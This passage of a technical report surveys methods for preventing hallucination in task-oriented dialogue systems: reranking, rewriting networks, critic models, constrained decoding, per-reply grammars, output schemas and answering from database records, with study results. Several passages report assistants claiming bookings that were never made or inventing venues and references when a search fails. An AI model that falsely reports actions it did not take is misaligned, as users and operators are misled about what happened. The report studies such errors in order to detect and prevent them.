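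Multiplying the scores can let fluency outweigh a missing slot. If a candidate omits one of five slots, its slot accuracy falls from 1 to 0.8. If GPT-2 assigns this candidate ten times the probability of the complete sentence, perhaps because it is shorter, its combined score is eight times as high. The ordered method prevents this because it uses fluency only to choose between candidates that are equal on everything else.

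The comparison by Ramirez and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that prioritising the act type improves slot accuracy, because their ordered method also puts fluency last and they did not test an order that starts with the slots. For televisions and laptops, multiplying the scores already gave the right act type in every output, so the improvement from ordering came entirely from the slots. Putting fluency last is probably the main reason for that improvement.

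Averaged over all the video-game experiments, ranking raised slot accuracy from 65.3% to 86.8% and act accuracy from 62.1% to 91.0%. GPT-3 did best, with a prompt that defined the act type and gave ten examples of it. Every output had the right act type, and slot accuracy was 99.81%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples per act type, or 900 in total, gave only 97.7% slot accuracy and 80.6% act accuracy, even with ranking.

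The GPT-3 figures are somewhat inflated, because the same classifier and script both selected the sentences and graded them. The test set also contained 40 acts of each type, whereas ViGGO's original test set has more long "inform" acts. On the original set, GPT-3's act accuracy was 95.6%. Still, two experts who read 100 ranked outputs from ChatGPT found no errors.

Ramirez and colleagues noticed that the slot scripts often missed added facts, so they had three annotators look for hallucinations in 360 video-game outputs per ranking method. Ranking by the product of the act, slot and fluency scores left 34 hallucinations. Including BLEU overlap with the string of slot values reduced this to 19, plausibly because BLEU penalises words that are not in that string. Ranking by overlap alone left only 14, but many of the sentences it selected were wrong in other ways. Across all the methods, the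 difference between those with and without BLEU was not statistically significant.

### When every candidate is wrong

A reranker cannot select a correct sentence if the generator hasn't produced one. In Dušek and colleagues' data-cleaning experiment, even the ideal reranker left some errors when the generator was trained on the noisy data, so some acts had no fully correct candidate.

Generating more candidates helps most when their errors are unrelated. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024) compares generating several candidates to sending a message several times over a noisy line. If the candidates are independent, the chance of choosing an unacceptable one approaches zero as their number grows, even with some kinds of imperfect reranker. For example, if each of ten candidates had an independent 20% chance of an error, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases.

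Candidates for the same act tend to share their errors. Those from a single beam search may differ by only a few words, and even two differently trained models can fail on the same acts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model failed the entailment check in 2.7% of cases and the prefix-tuned model in 1.5%. If these failures were independent, both models would fail in about 0.04% of cases, but the selected sentence failed in 1.1%. Some acts are probably hard for both models, and some of the failures may be false alarms that any wording would trigger.

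Ranking also helps little when the generator is weak. With GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, Ramirez and colleagues got fully correct outputs for at most 64% of the video-game acts. A simple safeguard is to add a template sentence to the candidates. It may sound stiff, but a well-written template ensures that at least one candidate is complete.

### Rewriting a faulty draft

Li and colleagues developed a network that repairs a faulty sentence, the Iterative Rectification Network. It works on delexicalised text in four steps:

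1. Retrieve the training sentence that shares the most slots with the act, or take a draft from another generator.
2. Compare the placeholders in the draft with the slots in the act.
3. If they differ, rewrite the draft from left to right. At each position, either copy a word or placeholder from the draft or generate a new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slots match or the number of rewrites reaches a limit, then fill in the values.

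For the act `inform(name=queen anne hotel, phone=4154412828)`, the retrieved draft is "`$NAME$` is a nice hotel", which lacks the phone number. The network rewrites it as "the phone number for `$NAME$` is `$PHONE$`". It can copy "is" and `$NAME$` from the draft, but it has to generate `$PHONE$`. The sentence's slots now match those in the act, so the rewriting stops and the system inserts the hotel's name and number.

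In training, the network receives a reward for matching the slots:

r = −|g(y) − g(x)|

As in the definition of slot consistency, g extracts the slots, here from the rewritten sentence y and the act x. Li and colleagues set the reward to zero if the two sets of slots are equal and make it negative otherwise, so the minus sign between the sets must mean the slots found in only one of them. With ordinary set subtraction, a sentence that only omits a slot would also receive zero. The hotel draft scores −1 because the phone number is missing, and the rewritten sentence scores 0.

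Li and colleagues add this reward to the network's rewards for fluency and copying, then train the network with REINFORCE, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a reward above a baseline.

Some drafts need several rewrites. In an example about a television, the act contains a name, a product family, a screen size and an audio system:

| Version | Slots expressed | Slot reward |
|---|---|---|
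| Draft from another generator | Name, family, size, price | −2 |
| First rewrite | Name, family, size | −1 |
| Second rewrite | Name, family, size | −1 |
| Third rewrite | Name, family, size, audio | 0 |

The first rewrite removes the unwanted price, the second only changes the wording, and the third adds the audio system.

The next table compares error rates on four datasets. RALSTM, a generator from 2017, was the best earlier system on all of them except the television dataset, where another system was best with an error rate of 0.60%.

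| System | Restaurants | Hotels | Laptops | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM | 0.38% | 3.07% | 0.79% | 2.31% |
| TGen | 0.84% | 4.14% | 0.87% | 2.32% |
| RALSTM | 0.16% | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| Retrieval and rewriting | 0.11% | 0.32% | 0.29% | 0.35% |

Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, Wen and colleagues measured 0.78% for SC-LSTM on hotels, a quarter of the rate given here.

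The quality of the first draft seems to matter little. When the network rewrote drafts from TGen, the error rate fell from 0.84% to 0.11% for restaurants and from 2.32% to 0.33% for televisions, almost exactly the rates it achieved with retrieved sentences. With drafts from RALSTM, the rates were lower, at 0.05% and 0.27%.

The training examples matter more. Generators make too few mistakes, and too many of the same kind, to train the rewriting network well. Li and colleagues therefore also paired dialogue acts with training sentences whose slots differed slightly from those in the act, and treated these sentences as faulty drafts. Leaving out these artificial mistakes raised the error rate on the laptop data from 0.29% to 0.83%, while leaving out training on the network's own failed rewrites raised it to 0.48%.

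The reward counts the same errors as the final evaluation, but rewriting also raised human ratings of how fully and exactly TGen's television sentences expressed the dialogue act, from an average of 4.49 to 4.72 out of 5. The network still can't repair errors that its check doesn't detect, such as an invented terrace or two swapped times.

### Language models that check a reply before it is sent

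More recent systems use language models to check and revise replies. *ToolRM* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a critic to penalise invented information and another that instructs an editor to rewrite the reply according to the critique. *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (2025) splits the work among agents that each handle one aspect of the reply, and a planner decides which agents to use and in what order.

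*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The assistant is a language model that calls tools, which are outside services such as a bus-booking system. The critic checks each reply for eight types of error before the user sees it. Many of these are errors in the tool call, such as searching for a bus before the user has given a date. Others are errors in what the user reads, such as contradicting the tool's result or confirming an action when the assistant has not called any tool. If the critic finds an error, it explains the problem and the assistant revises its reply once. The critic does not check the revised reply, which limits the delay.

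Hamad and colleagues built the critic by fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters. Half of its training dialogues contained an error that another language model had inserted. On test dialogues made in the same way, it found about 90% of the errors, and about 80% of its alarms were genuine. The table shows how often two assistants made all the necessary tool calls in a dialogue without taking an unnecessary action:

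| Assistant | No check | Checks itself | Critic gives only the error type | Critic explains the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

A third assistant's results varied too much between its two runs to be informative. A separate critic helped more than self-checking, especially when it explained what was wrong. However, these figures measure tool calls, not the wording of replies, and the assistants date from 2024. In a separate study, people judged whole replies from 100 dialogues with Claude 3 Sonnet. The critic's feedback led to a correct reply in 26.7% of cases and a better one in another 26.7%. These percentages presumably refer to replies that needed attention, since the critic found no error in 77% of turns.

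These methods slow the assistant's replies. The critic adds a model call to every turn, and a revision adds another. Reranking also takes time because the system must generate and check several sentences to send one. Ramirez and colleagues suggest training a smaller model on the selected sentences so that it can respond in real time without ranking.

The choice of checker also matters. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect errors in replies based on tool results. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms. The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, and the trained detector had two billion parameters.

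| Error in the reply | Prompted models | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the tool's result | 55–56 | 93 |
| Adds unsupported content | 68–71 | 96 |
| Offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform | 59–60 | 95 |
| Omits information the user asked for | 38–58 | 93 |

A small trained detector was much more accurate than larger models that were only prompted, although Ivanov and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026. The detector's advantage may be smaller in practice because most errors in the training and test data were inserted artificially, which can leave patterns that give them away. At first, 99% of replies that mentioned an unavailable action ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues removed this clue and another based on reply length, but others may remain.

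Rewording a sentence does not repair every error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to find and correct hallucinations in a conversation. In one of its examples, the assistant searches for a flight from London to Berlin but presents the result as a flight to Paris. The suggested correction is to admit the mistake and search again for Paris. Replacing "Paris" with "Berlin" would make the reply match the search result, but the user would still not have the right flight.

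## Blocking unsupported content while the sentence is being generated

Checking finished sentences does not help if every candidate is wrong. Constrained decoding intervenes earlier, while the generator is still writing. A generator produces a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a program works out which tokens would break a rule derived from the input, and the generator has to choose from the rest. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give a formula for this, here in shorter notation:

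p_c(y_t) = p(y_t) · 1[y_t ∈ A_t] / Z_t

Here p(y_t) is the probability the model assigns to token y_t given the words so far. A_t is the set of tokens the rules allow at this point, and 1[…] equals 1 for tokens in that set and 0 for others. Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a generator has written "Your table at Taberna is booked for Friday at" and gives "20:30" a probability of 0.6 and "19:30" a probability of 0.3. If the time in the dialogue act is 19:30 and the rules allow only that time, the probability of "20:30" drops to 0 and that of "19:30" rises to 1.

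The words so far don't show whether a time comes next or which rule applies, because the sentence could also continue with "our riverside branch". Some systems therefore make the generator label each phrase as it writes, so that a program can check the labels. Others use a grammar that defines every sentence the generator may produce.

### Trees and labelled brackets

Balakrishnan and colleagues used a labelled tree as input. Slots in the tree belong to dialogue acts, and discourse relations such as CONTRAST connect the acts, so the input specifies which facts to contrast. The original E2E restaurant data have only a flat list of slots. For JJ's Pub, the list includes the facts that the pub is not family-friendly and has a rating of 5 out of 5, but it doesn't specify whether to connect them with "but". The generator's choice may be wrong, because someone looking for a pub without children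 would see no contrast.

A tree also groups related values. One weather forecast in the data has a high in the 60s for the weekend and a low of 43 degrees for Sunday evening. Each temperature shares a branch with its date, which should make it harder to attach a temperature to the wrong day.

The generator is an ordinary LSTM network. It receives the tree as a string and learns to write a reply with the same labels in brackets around the words. One input is

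`[INFORM [name]] [CONTRAST [pricerange_expensive] [customerrating_high]]`

and a correct output, with this report's style of placeholder, is

`[INFORM [name $NAME$] is] [CONTRAST [pricerange_expensive expensive] but [customerrating_high highly rated]]`

Without the brackets, this reads "`$NAME$` is expensive but highly rated." During beam search, a program applies three rules to each partial sentence:

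1. Accept an opening bracket only if its label belongs directly under the part of the tree that is currently open, and has not already appeared there.
2. Accept a closing bracket, or the end of the sentence, only if everything under the open part has appeared.
3. Accept any ordinary word.

The following trace applies the rules to this input. It includes some wrong proposals to show what the program blocks.

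| Proposed next | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[INFORM` | Yes | It is the first part of the tree |
| `[name $NAME$]` | Yes | The name belongs under INFORM |
| "is" | Yes | It is an ordinary word |
| `[customerrating_high` | No | The rating belongs under CONTRAST |
| `]`, closing INFORM | Yes | The name has appeared |
| End of sentence | No | The contrast has not appeared |
| `[CONTRAST` | Yes | It is the next part of the tree |
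| `[pricerange_expensive expensive]` | Yes | The price belongs under CONTRAST |
| `]`, closing CONTRAST | No | The rating has not appeared |
| "but" | Yes | It is an ordinary word |
| `[pricerange_expensive` | No | The price has already appeared |
| `[customerrating_high highly rated]` | Yes | The rating belongs under CONTRAST |
| `]`, closing CONTRAST | Yes | The price and the rating have appeared |

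The rating could also have come before the price. But the program would reject "`$NAME$` is highly rated and expensive" if the generator put all three slots under INFORM, because the contrast would be missing. That sentence would have a slot error rate of zero.

Two refinements make the rules practical. If the same date occurs in several parts of the tree, the sentence needs to mention it only once. If a label such as INFORM occurs more than once, the program keeps track of every part of the tree that the new bracket could match until later labels determine which part it matches.

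The program discards a partial sentence as soon as it finds a fault, so beam search can keep another candidate in its place. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared this constraint with reranking finished sentences by whether their labels matched the tree. For restaurants, 94.9% of outputs matched with neither method, 97.6% with reranking and 99.3% with the constraint. For weather, the figures were 92.5%, 95.4% and 96.9%. Reranking therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the constraint's improvement.

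### How much the constraint adds

Annotators judged whether each reply was correct, with these results:

| Model | Restaurants | Restaurants, harder cases | Weather | Weather, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat input | 63.85% | 30.87% | 77.09% | 79.04% |
| Tree input | 83.85% | 54.35% | 87.61% | 85.97% |
| Tree input and constraint | 85.89% | 66.09% | 91.82% | 93.44% |

The harder restaurant cases all involve a contrast, while the harder weather cases involve contrasts, justifications or combinations of slots that did not occur in training.

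The tree produced most of the overall gain, adding 20.0 percentage points for restaurants and 10.5 for weather, while the constraint added 2.0 and 4.2. The constraint helped more in the harder cases, where it added 11.7 and 7.5 points. A developer who can't change how the generator chooses its words could therefore get much of the benefit by changing the input and training the generator to write the labels.

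Only part of the gain from the tree comes from fewer hallucinations and omissions. Annotators compared each reply with a human-written one and counted a missing contrast as an error. The flat input does not mark where a contrast belongs, so they penalised that model for omitting information it never received. Comparing the two tree models is fairer because both had the same input.

### Errors outside the brackets

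The program checks only labels, so ordinary words always pass. If the tree for the Taberna booking has no slot for seating, the program blocks the label `[seating`, but the generator can still write "terrace" as an ordinary word inside another bracket. Balakrishnan and colleagues observed this kind of problem, especially with unusual inputs. The generator can also open the correct bracket and put the wrong words in it, such as "cheap" under `pricerange_expensive`.

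In 22 of the 35 examined restaurant outputs on which the label check and the annotators disagreed, the tree lacked information that was in the human-written reply, apparently because the program that converted the restaurant data made a mistake. In 6, the annotators were confused. The other 7 contained real errors, including invented content and wrong words under a correct label.

To catch such errors, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained a second network to find slots in the finished sentences and removed outputs in which it detected a hallucination. Correctness among the remaining outputs rose to 87.4% for restaurants and 93.8% for weather. The filter leaves some requests without a reply, so a real assistant would need a fallback, such as a template.

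For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, the constrained generator produced no valid output, mostly getting stuck in repetitions such as "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the constraint causes this. The sentence cannot end until every label has appeared, so if the generator gives a missing label a very low probability, it can keep producing ordinary words indefinitely. The researchers left these inputs out of every model's scores. Counting them as failures would lower the constrained model's correctness for weather from 91.8% to about 90.4%.

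The same problem affects other uses of constrained decoding. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that a text can obey a grammar at every step and still run out of tokens before it reaches a valid ending. Their method estimates in advance how far each partial text is from a valid ending and discards those that are too far. They tested it on code and logical formulas, but a similar estimate might have saved some of the weather replies.

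### A grammar for each reply

Older generators that work entirely from a grammar can prevent hallucination completely, as Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, but someone has to write the grammar. In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) reduced this work by using handwritten rules to determine which replies are true and a language model to pick the one that sounds best.

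Their main test was a calendar assistant at Microsoft. Its generator starts from a small program that the system has run to answer the user, instead of a dialogue act. If the user asks "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", the program is

`nonEmpty(findEventsOnDate(tomorrow()))`

Suppose it finds one event, a product meeting at 10:00. The system then looks for rules that fit the program. Each rule contains code that tests whether the rule applies and collects the relevant facts, and a template that puts them into words. One published rule, for `findEventsOnDate`, counts the events, takes the first one, and uses the template "I found (number) event (date). It's (event)." Other rules supply wordings for the parts in parentheses, and the system copies names and numbers directly from the result.

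Together, the rules produce a grammar for this one reply. A simplified version might be:

```
REPLY → Yes, I found one event DATE. It's EVENT.
REPLY → Looks like it.
DATE  → tomorrow | on Friday
EVENT → the product meeting | the product meeting at 10:00
```

This grammar allows five replies. The language model writes one of them token by token, and a parser blocks every token that could not lead to a complete reply. After "Yes, I found", the only possible continuation is "one", and after "the product meeting at", it is "10:00". The model cannot add a second meeting or a different time, because the grammar allows no reply that contains them. Real grammars can allow an enormous number of replies, but the parser never has to list them.

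The bracket rules accept any ordinary word. The grammar restricts ordinary words too, so "terrace" can appear only if a grammar rule produces it.

Fang and colleagues wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours, and these rules could produce every reference reply in the nearly 10,000 examples used. However, the researchers kept only examples that the rules covered, and the rule writers could see the validation examples on which the system was later tested. The results therefore don't show how often the rules would fail on an unfamiliar kind of request.

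Crowdworkers judged replies to 297 requests:

| Source of the reply | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference reply | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The language model makes the replies fluent, but their truthfulness comes from the grammar, since even a reply chosen at random from those the grammar allows scores as well on truthfulness as the reference replies.

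The reference replies themselves scored only 92.3%, so the constrained model's score of 91.6% does not mean that 8.4% of its replies were false. Fang and colleagues attributed the 23 failures among the reference replies to questionable data (9), crowdworker mistakes (8) and tied votes (6). In a separate comparison of 100 requests, they found 19 false replies without the grammar and none with it.

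Even with the correct result in its prompt, the unconstrained model wrote "5:00 to 5:30" for an event from 4:00 to 4:30. When the result was removed from the prompt, the share of its replies that exactly matched the reference fell from 47% to 27%. With the grammar, the share fell only from 56% to 54%, because the grammar supplies the facts and the model hardly needs them in the prompt. The model had 220 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and a current one would probably copy times more reliably.

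Fang and colleagues also wrote 14 rules for MultiWOZ and rated the replies themselves. They judged all 100 of their system's replies truthful to the chosen action, compared with 89 of 100 from MTTOD, an existing system. Of MTTOD's other 11 replies, 7 had faulty placeholders and 4 had hallucinated content. Both systems worked from the same actions, but their generators differed in more than the grammar, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

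### What the guarantee depends on

The replies are accurate only if the rules are correct. The published rule for `findEventsOnDate` takes the first event without checking whether there are others. If there are two meetings on Monday, it could produce "I found 2 event on Monday. It's the product meeting." Fang and colleagues use the first sentence as an example of bad grammar, but the second is a more serious problem because it could lead the user to overlook the other meeting.

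A rule can also list several wordings for the language model to choose from. If a booking rule lists "is available" and "is booked" as equivalent, the model can output "is booked" when no booking was made, and the parser will accept it. But a developer can easily trace the error to the rule and correct it without retraining anything.

The guarantee also does not cover misunderstandings. In an example from Fang and colleagues, the user asks for a meeting with Sarah Smith, but the speech recogniser transcribes the name as "Tara Smith". A short confirmation would accurately describe the meeting the system created, but the user would not notice the mistake. The rules can prevent this by requiring the reply to name the person.

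Some true replies are of little use. One user asked, "Can you find me any events during last March?" These were the replies:

| Source | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reference | One event, "Dancing in Athenny", on March 17 from 4:00 to 4:30 |
| Without the grammar | One event, "Erin Go Bragh", on March 17 from 5:00 to 5:30 |
| With the grammar | "Looks like it." |

The invented name may come from a learned association, since "Erin go bragh" is an Irish slogan and March 17 is St Patrick's Day. The grammar kept the invented name out of the reply, but the user can't learn from the reply what the event was.

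In the comparison of 100 requests, 11 replies with the grammar omitted something that the reference mentioned, compared with 3 without it. For 7 of the 11, the unconstrained model's reply had contained something false. A calculation with invented numbers suggests how the constraint can turn a hallucination into an omission. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" as the opening and 0.1 to "Looks like it", but then favours the wrong event and assigns the true name only 0.02. The detailed true reply has a probability of at most 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, well below the 0.1 for "Looks like it", so a beam search that ranks sentences by the model's probabilities will choose the short reply.

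The result depends on how the search treats the blocked tokens. With the formula at the start of this section, the true name's probability rises to 1 once the program has blocked every other name. A system that picks tokens at random according to these new probabilities would start with "Yes" and then give the right event 90% of the time. If it instead chose between the two complete replies using the model's own probabilities, it would give that reply only about 15% of the time. *Text2Model* (2026) describes this mismatch as a known problem of constrained decoding. Here it happens to produce the more helpful reply, but it can also commit the model to a beginning that it can't finish naturally.

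Fang and colleagues suggest penalising short replies or giving the rules different weights. For a booking confirmation, it is simpler to leave short replies out of the grammar. If every permitted sentence contains the name, day, time, party size and reference, the model cannot omit any of them. Fang and colleagues note that designers can fix the level of detail this way.

### Forcing words in

A less demanding approach, which needs neither labelled training data nor a grammar, is to require certain words and leave the rest of the sentence free. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention its use in machine translation to ensure that a specified term appears in the output. For the Taberna booking, the program could prevent the sentence from ending until it contains "Taberna", "Friday", "19:30" and "K7Q2".

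The party size is harder, because it could appear as "four" or "4". Xu and Bouyarmane list later methods that enforce logical conditions, which could accept either form. Yes/no slots remain a problem, as they are for string matching.

Forcing the decoder to include certain words prevents it from omitting names, times and codes, but does little to prevent other errors. "Your terrace table for four at Taberna has moved from 19:30 to 20:30 on Friday, reference K7Q2" contains every required word, even if the terrace and the change of time were invented. A train confirmation with the departure and arrival times swapped also contains every required word. A slot error rate that relies on string matching misses the same errors, so it would make this method look better than it is.

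### Restricting names to a list

Another option is to let the generator write only names that are in the database. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) does this with a prefix tree, in which names that start the same way share a path until they diverge. Suppose a database contains the restaurants Curry Garden, Curry Prince and Cotto. After "Curry", the tree has branches only for "Garden" and "Prince", so the program blocks everything else, including "Palace". The method was designed for lists as long as Wikipedia's roughly six million entries. A longer list doesn't slow the search, because it follows only a few branches at a time.

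Tokens don't always end where the tree branches, so Xu and Bouyarmane work out beforehand which tokens fit at each point in the tree. Their method prepared lists of up to 10,000 values in less than a tenth of a second, and every output was on the list.

If the dialogue act contains Taberna and the database also lists Espana, the program will accept "Espana" even though it is the wrong name. When a dialogue act exists, the list should therefore contain only the value in the act, which has much the same effect as filling in a placeholder. Longer lists are more useful in systems without dialogue acts.

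Huang, Quan and Wang built such a system in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*. Their model first writes a complete database record, such as `[name] cityroomz [area] centre [type] hotel`. The prefix tree contains only complete records, so the model can't combine one hotel's name with another's area. The model then writes the reply with this record as an additional input. In one example, it copied the correct phone number for the restaurant Graffiti from the record, while an earlier system without this step gave a wrong number.

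Huang and colleagues also tested their system without the prefix tree on single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues:

| Measure | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| System offered something that met the user's needs | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| System also gave the details the user wanted | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| All details in a turn belong to one database record | 56.3% | 56.8% |

The tree helped somewhat with the user's goals but barely changed the consistency of individual turns, where the difference is within the variation between training runs. This is probably because the tree restricts only the record and leaves the reply unrestricted. The figures also understate consistency, because a reply that correctly describes two hotels counts as inconsistent.

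*Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that selects the most relevant database row and filters out names and values from other rows while it generates the reply. If it selects the right row, a phone number from another restaurant should not appear. The filter does not restrict the other words in the reply, so the system could still give the correct phone number but wrongly say that the restaurant has a terrace.

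### What current language-model software can enforce

The companies behind closed models restrict access to token probabilities, as *Text2Model* points out, so outside developers can't easily add their own constraints and must rely on the features the companies offer. The most common feature makes the output match a schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of value each may have.

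According to OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide, the output will include every required field and use only listed values where the schema has a list. A schema for the Taberna confirmation could require the time to be "19:30" and leave the message to the user as free text. This output would then be valid:

```
{"time": "19:30",
 "reference": "K7Q2",
 "message": "Your terrace table at Taberna is booked for 20:30."}
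```

The software checks each field separately and accepts any text as the message. OpenAI's guide warns that structured outputs can contain mistakes. An application can limit the harm from these mistakes by displaying the time and reference from the booking record instead of relying on the message for them.

A schema can even cause hallucinations. The model always tries to fill in the required fields, which OpenAI warns can lead to invented content when the input is unrelated to the schema. If the schema requires a booking reference and the booking has none, the model may well make one up. Developers can avoid this by allowing an empty value.

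OpenAI and Anthropic both support patterns for text, so the message field can have rules too. A pattern could require "Taberna", "Friday", "19:30" and "K7Q2" with any text in between, but that text could still mention a terrace or a time other than 19:30. XGrammar is an open-source tool for constrained decoding, and its *Structural Tag Usage* page similarly warns that an overly broad grammar can make later constraints ineffective.

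Requiring several values in any order is also difficult. Patterns often use a feature called lookahead to do this or to exclude a word, but Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page lists lookahead as unsupported, and OpenAI's grammars do not support it either. Without it, a pattern that allows the five Taberna values in any order has to cover all 120 orders.

The closest equivalent to the method of Fang and colleagues is in OpenAI's *function calling* guide. Developers can supply a complete grammar for the text that a model passes to a custom tool. If that tool displayed its text to the user, a grammar built from the booking could control every word of the confirmation. The guide recommends simple grammars and says grammar rules are not suited to controlling free text between fixed parts. It also warns that the model can produce long or repetitive output that follows the grammar but is wrong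 in meaning, like the weather generator's "will be be be".

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that constraints of this kind control form but not content, and *AGDecode* (2026) makes a similar point about grammars that check only syntax. This is true of a schema that stays the same for every booking, but, as the calendar assistant shows, a grammar that contains the facts of one particular booking also controls content, provided that it leaves no room for free text.

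Writing a new grammar for every reply slows the system down. Anthropic's software takes extra time to process a schema on first use, then stores it for 24 hours. A schema containing one diner's time and reference will rarely be useful again, so most confirmations would be delayed. Schemas are also limited in how many values they can list. OpenAI allows 1,000 per schema, and Xu and Bouyarmane report that Google's Gemini fails at about 120. A national restaurant directory would exceed both limits.

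Anthropic does not guarantee that a listed value will keep its capitalisation, so "Bar la Mar" might become "Bar La Mar". That is harmless in a restaurant name but could matter in a case-sensitive code. Both companies also state that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit, so a booking system still needs to check that the output is complete before sending it.

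## Language models that answer directly from database results

Many newer assistants have no dialogue act. One language model reads the conversation and the result of a database search or other tool call, then writes the reply. In the classic chain, the reply R_t depended on the conversation C_t and the chosen action A_t. Now it depends on the conversation and the returned results:

R_t = LLM(C_t, E_1, …, E_t)

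E_t is what the database or tool returned at turn t. The model decides in a single step what to tell the user and how to word it, so the reply can only be checked against E_t.

### A record in place of a dialogue act

Suppose a user asks for a Spanish restaurant in the centre with a table for four on Friday at eight, and the search returns this constructed record:

```
{"status": "ok", "name": "Taberna", "food": "Spanish",
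 "area": "centre", "seating": "indoor",
 "free_on_friday": ["19:30", "21:00"],
 "deposit": "£10 per person", "phone": "555 0142"}
```

In the classic design, the policy might choose `offer_booking(name=Taberna, day=Friday, time=19:30, people=4)`, leaving the generator four slots to express. Without a policy, the model has to pick the relevant fields itself. Suppose it writes "I've booked you a terrace table for four at Taberna on Friday at 20:00."

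| Part of the reply | Evidence to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna | Name in the record | Supported |
| For four, on Friday | The user's request | Supported |
| Terrace | Seating in the record | Contradicted |
| 20:00 | Free times in the record | Contradicted |
| "I've booked" | Log of tool calls | False, because the system only ran a search |
| No mention of the deposit | Deposit in the record | Depends on what the user needs to know |

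The database record is a better reference than the dialogue act for checking added content, because the record lists the seating. The scoring instructions in *SALMONN-duo* (2026), a paper on voice agents, distinguish contradicted content from unsupported content. Under these instructions, the terrace would be a "tool result mismatch" because it contradicts the record, while a promise of live music would be a "fabricated fact" because the record doesn't mention it.

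Omissions are harder to judge when the model answers from a full record. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts "omitted material caveats" as misrepresenting a tool's result. By that rule the reply should mention the deposit but can leave out the phone number, and someone has to judge which details are material.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define faithfulness to returned data formally. In simplified notation, every turn t must satisfy

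data(R_t) ⊆ E_1 ∪ … ∪ E_t

Here data(R_t) is the data reported in the reply. Slot consistency required two sets of slots to be equal, but this condition only requires the results to contain everything in the reply, so a reply that leaves out the deposit passes. Read literally, the condition also allows a reply to give one restaurant's phone number as another's, if the search returned both restaurants. Cao and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge each conversation instead of comparing sets. A separate condition requires the actions claimed in the replies to match those the system carried out, which rules out the false booking.

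Errors are also harder to trace without a dialogue act. If the model wrongly writes 20:00, it may have misread the available times or repeated the time the user asked for. With a dialogue act, a developer could at least check whether the wrong time was already in the act before it was verbalised.

### Offers of places that are not in the database

*Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (Hudeček and Dušek, 2023) was an early test of this design. It used ChatGPT and four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for the task. At each turn, the model identified the domain and updated the dialogue state. A program then searched the database, and the model wrote a reply from the conversation, the state and the search results.

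Hudeček and Dušek read about 20 dialogues per model, all chosen from those that an automatic measure had marked as failures. In roughly 10–20% of them, or only two to four dialogues per model, they found replies with no basis in the input, such as offers of places that were not in the database. The rate across all dialogues was probably lower, since the sample included only marked failures. The models were instructed to write placeholders for names and other values but sometimes did not, which is presumably how some invented names got into the replies.

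Hudeček and Dušek considered these errors "inherent", meaning that prompt changes would probably not fix them easily. Later work with other models suggests that prompts can help considerably, at least when the database search fails.

### When the database returns nothing useful

A model has the strongest reason to invent something when it has no result to report. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, created such situations deliberately. They took the user's opening message from test dialogues in MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset and paired it with one of four database responses:

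- **Valid result:** the model should report it.
- **No match:** the model should admit this and suggest relaxing the requirements.
- **Wrong domain:** the database might return hotels when the user wants a restaurant. The model should notice and check with the user.
- **Error:** the database times out or is unavailable. The model should apologise and ask the user to try again.

The test used 100 dialogues per condition from each dataset. Six open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters replied to every dialogue under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave no special instructions. The honesty prompt instructed the model to acknowledge failures and not to hallucinate. The guided prompt set out what to do for each value of the database's status field, and prohibited inventing venues, booking references or confirmations.

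The table shows how often the models fabricated a result, averaged over the six:

| Database response | MultiWOZ, plain | MultiWOZ, guided | Schema-Guided, plain | Schema-Guided, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 34.3% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Error | 39.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Valid result | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Published average | 30.5% | 15.3% | 20.9% | 12.2% |

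The guided prompt cut fabrication by half on MultiWOZ and by 42% on the Schema-Guided data. The honesty prompt reduced fabrication less on MultiWOZ, to an average of 20.6%, but nearly matched the guided prompt on the Schema-Guided data, at 14.0%.

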